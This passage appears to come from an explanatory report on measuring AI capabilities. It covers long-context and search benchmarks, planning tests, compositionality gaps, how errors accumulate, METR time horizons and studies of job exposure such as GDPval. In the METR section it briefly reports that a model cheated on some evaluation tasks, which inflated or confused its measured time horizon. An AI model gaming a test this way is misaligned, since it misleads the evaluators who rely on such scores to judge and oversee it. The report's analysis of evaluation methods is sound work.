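| Test | Skill | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR, 256,000 tokens | Finding a passage among distractors | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| MRCR, 1 million tokens | The same, in a longer input | 78.3% | 32.2% |
| BrowseComp | Searching the web | 83.7% | 79.3% |
| DeepSearchQA | Searching the web for complete lists | 91.3% | 89.1% |
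| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs | 80.8% | 87.6% |

An Anthropic engineer explained at the time that the company was already phasing out MRCR, but had kept it in the system card for the sake of honesty. He said it was being phased out because it piles up distractors to trick the model, which is not how people use long inputs, and because Anthropic cares more about whether a model can work with a long input than whether it can find one item in it. The company had already left MRCR out of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reporting another test, GraphWalks, instead, and planned to do the same for later models.

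A GraphWalks item gives the model a long list of links between meaningless labels, which can fill most of the input. In a tiny version, the model might be given the links k3 → m8, t2 → w9, b6 → k3, k3 → t2 and m8 → r5, and have to name the labels exactly two steps from k3. It has to find both links that start at k3, which lead to m8 and t2, and then the links that start at m8 and t2, which lead to r5 and w9. If it overlooks k3 → t2, it will also miss w9.

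GraphWalks is closer to some real work, such as following a function through a large program, because the model has to use what it finds. Anthropic's first reason is less convincing, because lists of random labels are no more natural than repeated poems, and people do sometimes need to pick one passage from many that look alike. The hospital's trial reports may contain dozens of nearly identical tables of side effects, and the system has to take the numbers from the one for the right dose and week. GraphWalks is also less specific, since a model could do better on it by reasoning better, even if it had become worse at finding things. Anthropic dropped MRCR just after a bad result, which looks suspicious, but it did publish that result. A customer whose work resembles MRCR should take the fall in the score seriously, whatever happens on GraphWalks.

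A developer can sometimes change the harness so that the model doesn't have to find a passage by reading a long input. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the 2026 ARC Prize for best paper with a system that stores a full history of what the model has seen and done and lets the model search it with code. The model then has to write a good search, which is a different skill with different failures.

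### Searching outside sources

Tests of search ask for information that is somewhere on the web or in a database. BrowseComp uses questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. DeepSearchQA asks for complete lists, which calls for a score that penalises both omissions and wrong entries. The usual one is F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the system's entries that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct entries that it found. Suppose ten trials of a drug exist and the system lists eight, of which six are correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. The hospital would care more about the four missing trials than the two wrong entries, which a pharmacist can quickly delete, so F1 alone is not quite the measure it needs.

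Search scores are also hard to interpret because a question that would otherwise take ten careful steps may take only one if the agent happens to find a published answer. Examiners can hide published answers, as Gumus did with the Cochrane reviews, but then they measure search and synthesis together. If they leave them in, a high score may only show that the answer was easy to find once the agent had the right page. Opus 4.7's small losses on the two web tests at least suggest that its much larger loss on MRCR did not carry over to searching, where the model reads many shorter texts.

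### Planning that a program can check

Planning is the ability to find a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to a goal. The classic test is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand moves one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. In one example, block C starts on block A, block B is on the table next to them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

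An obvious first step is to put B on C, since the goal requires it. But C is still on A, so A is now at the bottom of a tower, and the robot will have to take the tower apart again. The right plan starts with a move that the goal never mentions:

1. Put C on the table.
2. Put B on C.
3. Put A on B.

A program can check any plan for rearranging blocks by carrying it out one step at a time. It confirms that each move is legal, updates the blocks' positions and compares the final arrangement with the goal. This requires no human graders, and a correct plan counts even if the test's designer never thought of it.

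PlanBench, a widely used set of planning problems, helped establish the view that language models cannot plan. It also includes versions with disguised names, in which "pick up" might be replaced by a word with no connection to blocks. A planning program does equally well on both versions because it treats names as arbitrary labels. Language models did much worse on the disguised problems, and early ones solved none of them. This suggested that they were relying on familiar words.

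### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles, including Blocks World and the Tower of Hanoi. It reported that the models' accuracy collapsed when the puzzles became too hard, and that the models also produced shorter reasoning. Critics replied that the test had counted other problems as failures of reasoning.

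*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the Tower of Hanoi test required models to write out every move, which made the answers very long. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. Even at five tokens a move, that is about 164,000 tokens, more than many models could write in one answer. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, did very well when asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they used fewer than 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* describes these tests as preliminary.

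The second was that some items had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible with too many pairs, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that the original test included impossible versions, which a model could only fail.

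Shojaee and colleagues accepted this point and limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They replied that most models already failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves. They also reported that models given the full algorithm, so that they only had to follow the steps, still broke down at about the same puzzle size as without it. This happened both on the Tower of Hanoi and on a less familiar puzzle with jumping checkers.

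The critics were right about the impossible items, and the length limit is a good explanation for failures on very tall towers, but it cannot explain a failure to write 11 moves. The short programs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the solution to the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model may have recalled. Models that failed even when given the algorithm were failing to carry out a plan, rather than to find one. The *Comment* similarly notes that each move in the Tower of Hanoi is trivial to choose, however many there are. River Crossing and Blocks World are better tests of planning because they offer more real choices with far fewer moves. All of these results come from models of early and mid 2025.

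### Newer planning results

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested later models on much harder problems. Their Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some plans are more than 1,000 steps long, compared with at most five blocks and 16 steps in PlanBench. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, such as delivering packages, running a lift and pushing boxes through a warehouse. The models received the rules in a formal language and could not use tools. A checking program rejected every invalid plan. For comparison, the researchers gave three planning programs 30 minutes per problem. They later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

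| System | Solved, out of 360 | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Many of the plans had more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote a correct one with 1,729. Both results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models cannot plan. Whatever limited the models in the Apple test was not a permanent barrier to carrying out long sequences.

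The lead is small, though, and depends on the domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the best planning program solved 31. On Rovers, a domain about exploring another planet, Gemini solved 16 and the best program solved 34. Someone who knew which of the three planning programs to use in each domain would have solved 253 problems in total, slightly more than Gemini.

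Random names still lowered the models' scores, but by much less in the newer models. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 6% fewer. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it recognised four of the eight disguised domains from their structure. For example, it worked out that one puzzle was Sokoban, the box-pushing game, with every name changed. Its success does not seem to depend on recognising a domain and remembering similar problems, because it lost seven problems both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the four it did not (from 141 to 134).

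Planning programs still need far less computing power than the language models, which require large clusters of specialised hardware. They run on a single processor and often finish in seconds. Some can also guarantee the shortest possible plan. Corrêa and colleagues did not ask for this and consider it a much harder problem. Language models have the advantage of accepting a request in ordinary words, whereas a planning program needs an expert to write out the rules first.

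All of these tests give the system complete rules and a clear goal, and nothing unexpected happens while it carries out the plan. That makes plans easy to check, but it leaves out revising a plan, the step that went wrong in the hospital example. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing revision, because a player who has misunderstood the rules finds out only by acting and then has to make a new plan. The recent scores on it are therefore better evidence of flexible planning than solved Blocksworld problems are. However, a player in a game still finds out promptly when a plan has failed, whereas a literature review that missed half the evidence may look finished.

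## Whether skills measured separately work together

Separate tests of reasoning, retrieval and planning support a claim about a whole job only if a system with every skill a task needs can also do the task. The hospital's literature review showed how that assumption could fail. Researchers have tested it directly, starting with questions that combine just two facts.

### The compositionality gap

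Anyone who knows that Hamlet is a prince of Denmark and that the capital of Denmark is Copenhagen can name the capital of Hamlet's country. In 2022 Press and colleagues found that language models often failed at this. They asked models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, each of which required two pieces of knowledge. The models got many of these questions wrong even when they answered both of the simpler questions correctly. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap:

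gap = (both facts right, combined answer wrong) / (both facts right)

Suppose a model attempts 100 such questions, gets both facts right for 80 of them, and gives the right combined answer to 60 of those 80. Its gap is 20/80, or 25%. The other 20 questions don't count, because the model got at least one fact wrong.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeated the test with newer models and other kinds of task, such as finding a word's opposite and translating that into Spanish. On four of these tasks, the gap shrank from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but the largest did no better than the 70-billion-parameter model. Those models had to answer immediately, and models that reason before answering did better. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. It was 41% for DeepSeek-V3 and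 31% for DeepSeek-R1.

Newer models have replaced these 2025 ones, so 18% is not an estimate for today's best systems. Small models still often fail to combine facts they know separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a test of three models with one to two billion parameters on 20 chains of two facts. Each model knew at least 19 of the first facts and all 20 of the second, but correctly combined only 11 or 12 of the pairs. A typical mistake was to stop at the first fact and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country.

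Studies of what happens inside a model suggest one reason it can fail to combine facts it recalls separately. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), a model often retrieves the linking fact in its early layers, but the later layers don't use it. Training also affects whether a model can combine facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) used questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" For a held-out group of people, the model usually failed to answer, even when it could name the friend and give the friend's birthday when asked separately.

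A correct combined answer doesn't prove that the model joined two facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's internal calculations. When the model translated the opposite of a word, the opposite usually appeared before the translation. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, it usually seemed to go straight from film to year, without the director's name appearing. Accuracy depended only weakly on which route the model took. Such a shortcut may work well for famous films but not help with films that rarely appeared in the model's training data.

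Written reasoning probably narrows the gap because once a model has written "Hamlet's country is Denmark", it only has to answer a question about Denmark. Khandelwal and Pavlick are cautious about this explanation, since OpenAI hasn't published how o4-mini works.

### How errors build up

Most jobs take far more than two steps. With independent errors, the chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ, where p is the success rate per step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest task a system can complete with a chosen probability s:

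H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, s is 0.5.

| Success per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | Steps with an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 69 |
| 99%, with most errors caught | 98% | 90% | 636 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it finish tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can make progress seem to slow while the length of task a model can finish is still growing fast.

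The third row of the table assumes that the system notices 90% of its errors and retries the step once. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891

and 0.99891¹⁰⁰ is about 90%. Catching most mistakes is thus worth nearly as much as making a tenth as many. Tests of single steps usually leave this skill out.

All of these figures assume that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. But one mistake can make others more likely or less likely. Suppose a system misunderstands the instructions in 5% of projects and gets only 80% of the steps right in those, but makes no mistakes in the rest. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%, but it finishes about 95% of hundred-step projects without a mistake, because all its errors fall in the other 5%.

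Retries can also help less than calculated. A system that misreads a badly formatted table may misread it the same way the second time. If only half of the retries succeed, the chance of completing 100 steps drops from 90% to 58%, and errors that cause more errors can lower it even more.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make more mistakes as a task goes on. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Models were much more accurate at looking up and adding when the researchers tested the two operations separately than when the task combined them.

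All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69.

Accuracy might have fallen because the growing record of the conversation was harder to handle, or because the model's own mistakes in that record caused it to make more. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written, and varied how many were wrong. Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length mattered. But accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in a plausible way, and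 if the text is full of mistakes, a plausible continuation contains more of them.

Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the problem of length for up to 100 turns, but they did not overcome self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns helped models that did not reason.

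Reasoning also allowed models to do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not add more than six numbers, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps and Claude one in 1,900, so both would have scores that round to 100% on an ordinary test.

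These results support the view that some of the failures in the dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* were failures to carry out a plan rather than to find one. They are weaker evidence about real work, where there are many possible actions and several plans may be right. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. The scoring also gave no credit to a model that noticed a wrong total and corrected it.

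### METR's time horizons

Counting steps is harder when a task has no obvious units. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. The last version of its test suite for which it published a full set of results had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

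1. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times.
2. An AI agent makes six attempts at each task, and a program scores them.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

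A two-hour horizon means that an agent has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve, a formula from METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

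horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

If h is two hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the 99% horizon is a little over one minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks. But a hospital is likely to care more about the 99% horizon than about the two-hour figure.

Even when the average success rate is 50%, success also varies a lot between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six attempts on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, it would have succeeded in all six on under 2% of the tasks and failed in all six on another 2% or so. On many tasks, trying again would not have helped GPT-5, because it seems to have lacked something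 the task required.

Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about four minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March thought that forecast much too conservative. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks long enough to test Opus 4.6, and many of the human completion times for those tasks were estimates.

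In May, METR warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

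METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. But measurement is also becoming harder, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at programming.

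In a January 2026 note, one of the method's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of the time horizons (METR, 2026). Later reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a consistent error in the human times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

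The same proportional increase in time horizon can require different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of the 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

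METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't prove AI can do a day's work in any job. Its tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, and the people it timed were new to each project. Someone who knows the project would often be faster. Agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from another index of model ability, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. The gap is still too large to ignore, and it fits METR's warning about messy work.

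METR's definition treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Sinha's long sums would not count as long tasks either, because several people could each add up part of the list. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Such tasks require memory and the ability to revise a plan, so a weakness in either could keep a system's time horizon short even if its other skills are strong.

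### Weak links and workarounds

Whether one weak skill spoils the whole depends on how the task combines them. Suppose a system recalls the right dose of a drug 80% of the time and finds it in a database 90% of the time. If either route will do, the two fail independently, and the system can tell which answer is right, it succeeds 98% of the time:

1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98

Suppose an AI system finds the right dose in a database 90% of the time and correctly adjusts a dose for a patient's kidney function 80% of the time. If errors in the two steps are independent, it will get both right only 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8).

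When a task needs every skill, a system's success rate can't exceed that of its weakest skill. A system with nine skills at 99% and one at 50% will complete a task that needs all ten about 46% of the time. Perfecting the nine strong skills would raise this only to 50%, while raising the weak one to 99% would bring it to 90%. Burnell and colleagues expect such limits in practice. For example, they think a system that can't plan would struggle with long tasks, and one with poor social understanding would struggle with complicated dealings with people.

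Real tasks mix the two patterns, which fits the compromise between averages that worked best for Zhou and colleagues.

Hendrycks and colleagues worry that a system can look more general than it is by compensating for its weaknesses. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give two main examples. A model that can't store lasting memories can reread a very long input containing everything it has done so far. A model that invents facts can look them up with a search tool. In both cases the system may pass a test while the weakness remains.

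One could argue that a successful workaround is a capability of the system. People keep diaries and look things up, and a pharmacist who checks a dose is still considered competent. Written reasoning is a workaround for models that can't combine two facts in a single step, and it has become an ordinary part of how they work. Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system, including its tools, is consistent with this view.

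The reply is right about any claim that covers the system as people will use it. It gives weaker support to a claim of general capability, because a substitute has its own limits. Suppose the hospital's review produces 200,000 tokens of searches, papers and corrections a day. A million-token input would be full after five days, and the system would then need a way to choose what to leave out. Well before that, the model may have trouble picking one correction out of many similar ones, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in the test with repeated requests. Long inputs can replace lasting memory for a project of a few days, but they do so poorly over a year.

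Search has a different limit, because the model has to know when to use it. Suppose a model would recall 10% of doses wrongly, and doubts 80% of those. If it looks up every dose it doubts and always finds the right one, 2% of its answers will still be wrong, and it will give them with confidence. A better search tool won't reduce that figure. The model would have to judge its own knowledge better, or the harness would have to make it look up every dose.

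Examiners can measure how much a system depends on a workaround by testing the system with and without it. The two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses came close to doing this for memory, and GPT-6.2 Astra lost 30 points when it had to rely on its own notes. If the hospital's computers have no internet access, the hospital needs the system's score without web search, because a score earned with web search is a poor guide to the doses the system will recommend there.

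## What component skills show about automating work

Passing a test of every skill that a literature review requires would not show that the hospital's AI system can do the job of the pharmacist who writes the reviews. The system might fail to combine the skills, and the job includes parts that nobody wrote down, such as telling a doctor that she has asked the wrong question. Even if the system could do the job, whether the hospital still needed the pharmacist would depend partly on choices that people make, including who checks the system's work and who answers for its mistakes. If reviews become cheap, doctors may also ask for so many more that the pharmacist is busier than before.

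### From jobs to tasks, and from tasks to skills

Most research on the first inference starts from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O*NET lists each occupation's tasks, more than 19,000 in all, and rates how important each of 52 abilities is to that occupation.

In 2021 Songül Tolan and colleagues linked 59 kinds of work task to 14 cognitive abilities, and those abilities to 328 AI benchmarks. A pharmacist's task of checking prescriptions, for instance, might draw on attention and reading comprehension, which some of the benchmarks test. But Tolan and colleagues measured how much research each benchmark attracted, not how well AI systems did on it. A job could therefore rank high because many researchers were working on a problem that no system had solved.

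Later versions use test results. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) estimates how capable AI is at each of the 52 abilities, partly from benchmarks such as SWE-bench. It then averages the estimates for each occupation, giving more weight to the abilities that matter most in that occupation. The weak point is inferring abilities from benchmarks, because few benchmarks test one ability at a time. According to a meta-analysis cited in *Working with AI* (2025), benchmarks of occupational tasks also cover software development disproportionately and leave out much other work.

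### Why judgements of exposure date quickly

Other researchers ask directly whether AI could help with each task, without considering its component skills. The best-known scores come from Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 paper *GPTs are GPTs*. They counted a task as exposed if access to a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. People and GPT-4 judged the tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most widely quoted result, that about 80% of US workers have at least 10% of their tasks exposed and 19% have at least half.

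These numbers describe the language models of early 2023, yet policy studies still use them. Redoing them with newer models isn't a simple fix, because the results vary between models. When Yin and colleagues gave the same rubric to ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, average exposure differed between the models by a factor of 3.6. Much of that gap probably depends on which model does the rating. Lund and colleagues see it partly as a sign of progress since 2023, but progress can't explain why ratings differ between models of roughly the same age. The ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

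*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scores 19,265 O*NET task statements. It treats the scores as a product of 2026 and does not use them to measure how exposed a job was in 2022. The scores have a correlation of 0.60 with a measure of how people use Anthropic's models, but the correlation is only 0.48 among cognitive occupations, where the scores account for less than a quarter of the variation in use.

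Lund and colleagues describe a study by Frank and colleagues in which no single exposure score predicted unemployment risk well, but a combination of five accounted for about 30% of the variation in that risk between occupations. The individual scores correlated weakly with one another, and sometimes negatively.

All of these measures assume that a job is the sum of its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that if that assumption is wrong, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

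### Matching AI systems to what workers need

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, try to keep their assessments from going out of date by measuring the demands of the work separately from the capabilities of AI systems. They ask workers only about the work, because workers know what it requires but are poor judges of what an unfamiliar AI system can do. When a new model comes out, the researchers need to redo only the AI measurements.

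The researchers began with 18 capabilities that most adults share, such as working memory, planning, language, causal reasoning and understanding other people's beliefs. For each, they wrote a rubric with six demand levels, following Zhou and colleagues' method. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then used the rubrics to rate 19,535 items from existing benchmarks.

The researchers dropped two capabilities, attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned), because the two models' ratings of how much the items required them did not agree. Many of the other 16 were hard to tell apart because they tended to appear together in the same items, so the researchers merged them into eight dimensions. For example, planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning became one dimension.

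They then estimated the level of six AI systems on each dimension. The scale is logarithmic, so each additional point means about 2.7 times the capability. Here are four of the eight dimensions.

| System | Factual memory | Language | Integrating information | Planning and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.25 | 5.03 | 4.90 | 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.12 | 4.96 | 5.06 | 2.37 |
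| o4-mini | 6.34 | 2.90 | 2.92 | 1.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.73 | 4.93 | 2.21 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.17 | 2.22 | 4.19 | 1.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.95 | 4.07 | 2.91 | 2.31 |

Five of the six systems have similar memory for facts. The two strongest systems are clearly better than the others at integrating information, and Gemini 3.1 Pro is also far ahead in planning. On average the systems did worst at reasoning about objects and their uses, and at keeping track of things out of sight. All six are small or older models by the standards of late 2026.

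For the other half of the study, the researchers collected 539 questionnaires and kept 410 after quality checks. The respondents worked in six domains: warehouses and logistics; manufacture and repair; data and programming; administration and planning; customer service, marketing and HR; and hospitality, sales and client care. Each person picked the five work activities most important to their role from a set of 18. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, chose the five capabilities it would need most and divided 100 points among those capabilities.

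People in very different jobs gave similar answers. They gave the most points to planning, language and memory (factual, working and procedural) for nearly every activity. Problem solving and decision making ranked at or near the top in every domain. Their answers differed in the secondary needs. Warehouse workers gave more points to spatial reasoning, and hospitality workers gave more to understanding other people.

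### What the suitability scores say

A suitability score combines the two halves. With the study's standard settings, it is the average of a system's capability levels, weighted by the points that workers gave them:

log S = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Each c is a capability level from the scale above, and the weights w add up to 1. Take a made-up activity that is 40% language, 30% factual memory and 30% planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores

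0.4 × 5.03 + 0.3 × 6.25 + 0.3 × 4.25 = 5.16

and GPT-4o-mini scores

0.4 × 4.93 + 0.3 × 5.73 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 3.70

These are some of the actual scores, averaged over the six systems and all respondents.

| Work activity | Suitability (log S) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Admin | 3.47 | 3.24–3.71 |
| Researching | 3.31 | 3.07–3.55 |
| Building rapport | 3.18 | 2.93–3.42 |
| Checking | 2.94 | 2.70–3.17 |
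| Coding | 2.76 | 2.52–2.99 |
| Problem solving | 2.72 | 2.49–2.95 |
| Long-term planning | 2.50 | 2.28–2.73 |
| Tool use | 2.43 | 2.19–2.67 |

Prunty and colleagues stress that these scores compare systems and activities, but don't test whether a system has the level of capability a task requires. Workers said how important each capability is, not how much of it the task requires. Spelling is important in a pharmacist's notes, for example, but the level required is low. In the made-up example, GPT-4o-mini gets a fairly good score of 3.70 with almost no ability to plan, yet it might fail every time the activity required a plan. The researchers therefore recommend using the scores to choose candidates for a pilot, just as an aptitude test can shortlist applicants without replacing their probation.

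Some of the results show why a pilot is necessary. Coding ranks eleventh of the 18 activities, below building rapport, although programming is the work that language models have changed most. Only about 20 people rated it, and the researchers also suggest that human programmers rely on planning and procedural memory while an AI system may get to working code by another route. The questionnaire defined tool use as using physical tools and one's hands. None of the six systems has hands, but tool use still receives a score because the 18 capabilities include no motor skills. In customer service, marketing and HR, it scores 3.76, higher than any other activity.

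To find where AI would be most useful, the researchers multiplied each activity's suitability by its importance. Researching, admin and data analysis ranked highest, and problem solving ranked eleventh. The ranking depends on how importance is measured. The published figures imply an importance rating of about 3.3 out of 5 for researching, which looks like an average over only the people who picked it. The study's other measure counts a zero for each person who didn't pick the activity. On that measure, problem solving is the most important activity and would rise to about second place in the ranking.

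The profiles added little to the choice between systems in this case. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. Their plain accuracy on the benchmark items gave the same order.

Nobody has yet checked whether systems with higher suitability scores do better in the jobs concerned. The researchers simulated 20 agents with known capabilities, and the method recovered those capabilities well, with an average correlation of 0.84. However, they used the same statistical assumptions to create the agents and to measure them.

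### GDPval: finished work from 44 occupations

End-to-end evaluations test a system on the work itself, so evaluators don't have to decide which skills a job needs. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose nine large sectors of the US economy and 44 mostly digital occupations within them, including law, nursing and sales. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, slide deck or spreadsheet. A typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

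Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's, without being told which was which. In the first results, on 220 of the tasks, they judged Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human's 47.6% of the time. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026. Companies have released much stronger models since.

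OpenAI, which created the test, also estimated how much time a model would save. Suppose an expert has the model try a task, reviews the result, and does the work herself if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R is the time to review its work, w is the share of tasks on which the model beats the human, and H is the expert's own time. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a w of 39%, so

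T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, she would have been slower than working alone. Even a model that always won would make her only about 3.6 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes checking each result. The estimate is pessimistic in one way, because she might repair a flawed draft instead of starting again, but it leaves out the consequences of errors she misses. When experts looked again at tasks GPT-5 had lost, they rated roughly 3% of its failures as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

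GDPval's tasks are also tidier than a job because each request contains everything the system needs to know. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the context. GDPval also excludes work that depends on conversations with colleagues, a company's own software or extensive unwritten knowledge. Brand and Burnham therefore expect a very high score to mean that professionals delegate and check more of their work, not that AI has taken over their jobs.

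### The Remote Labor Index: projects that clients paid for

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 whole projects, most of which freelancers had already sold to clients. They include architectural plans, animations, product designs, games and data analysis. On average, the projects took the freelancers 29 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less. The agent gets the client's brief and files. Three people then decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

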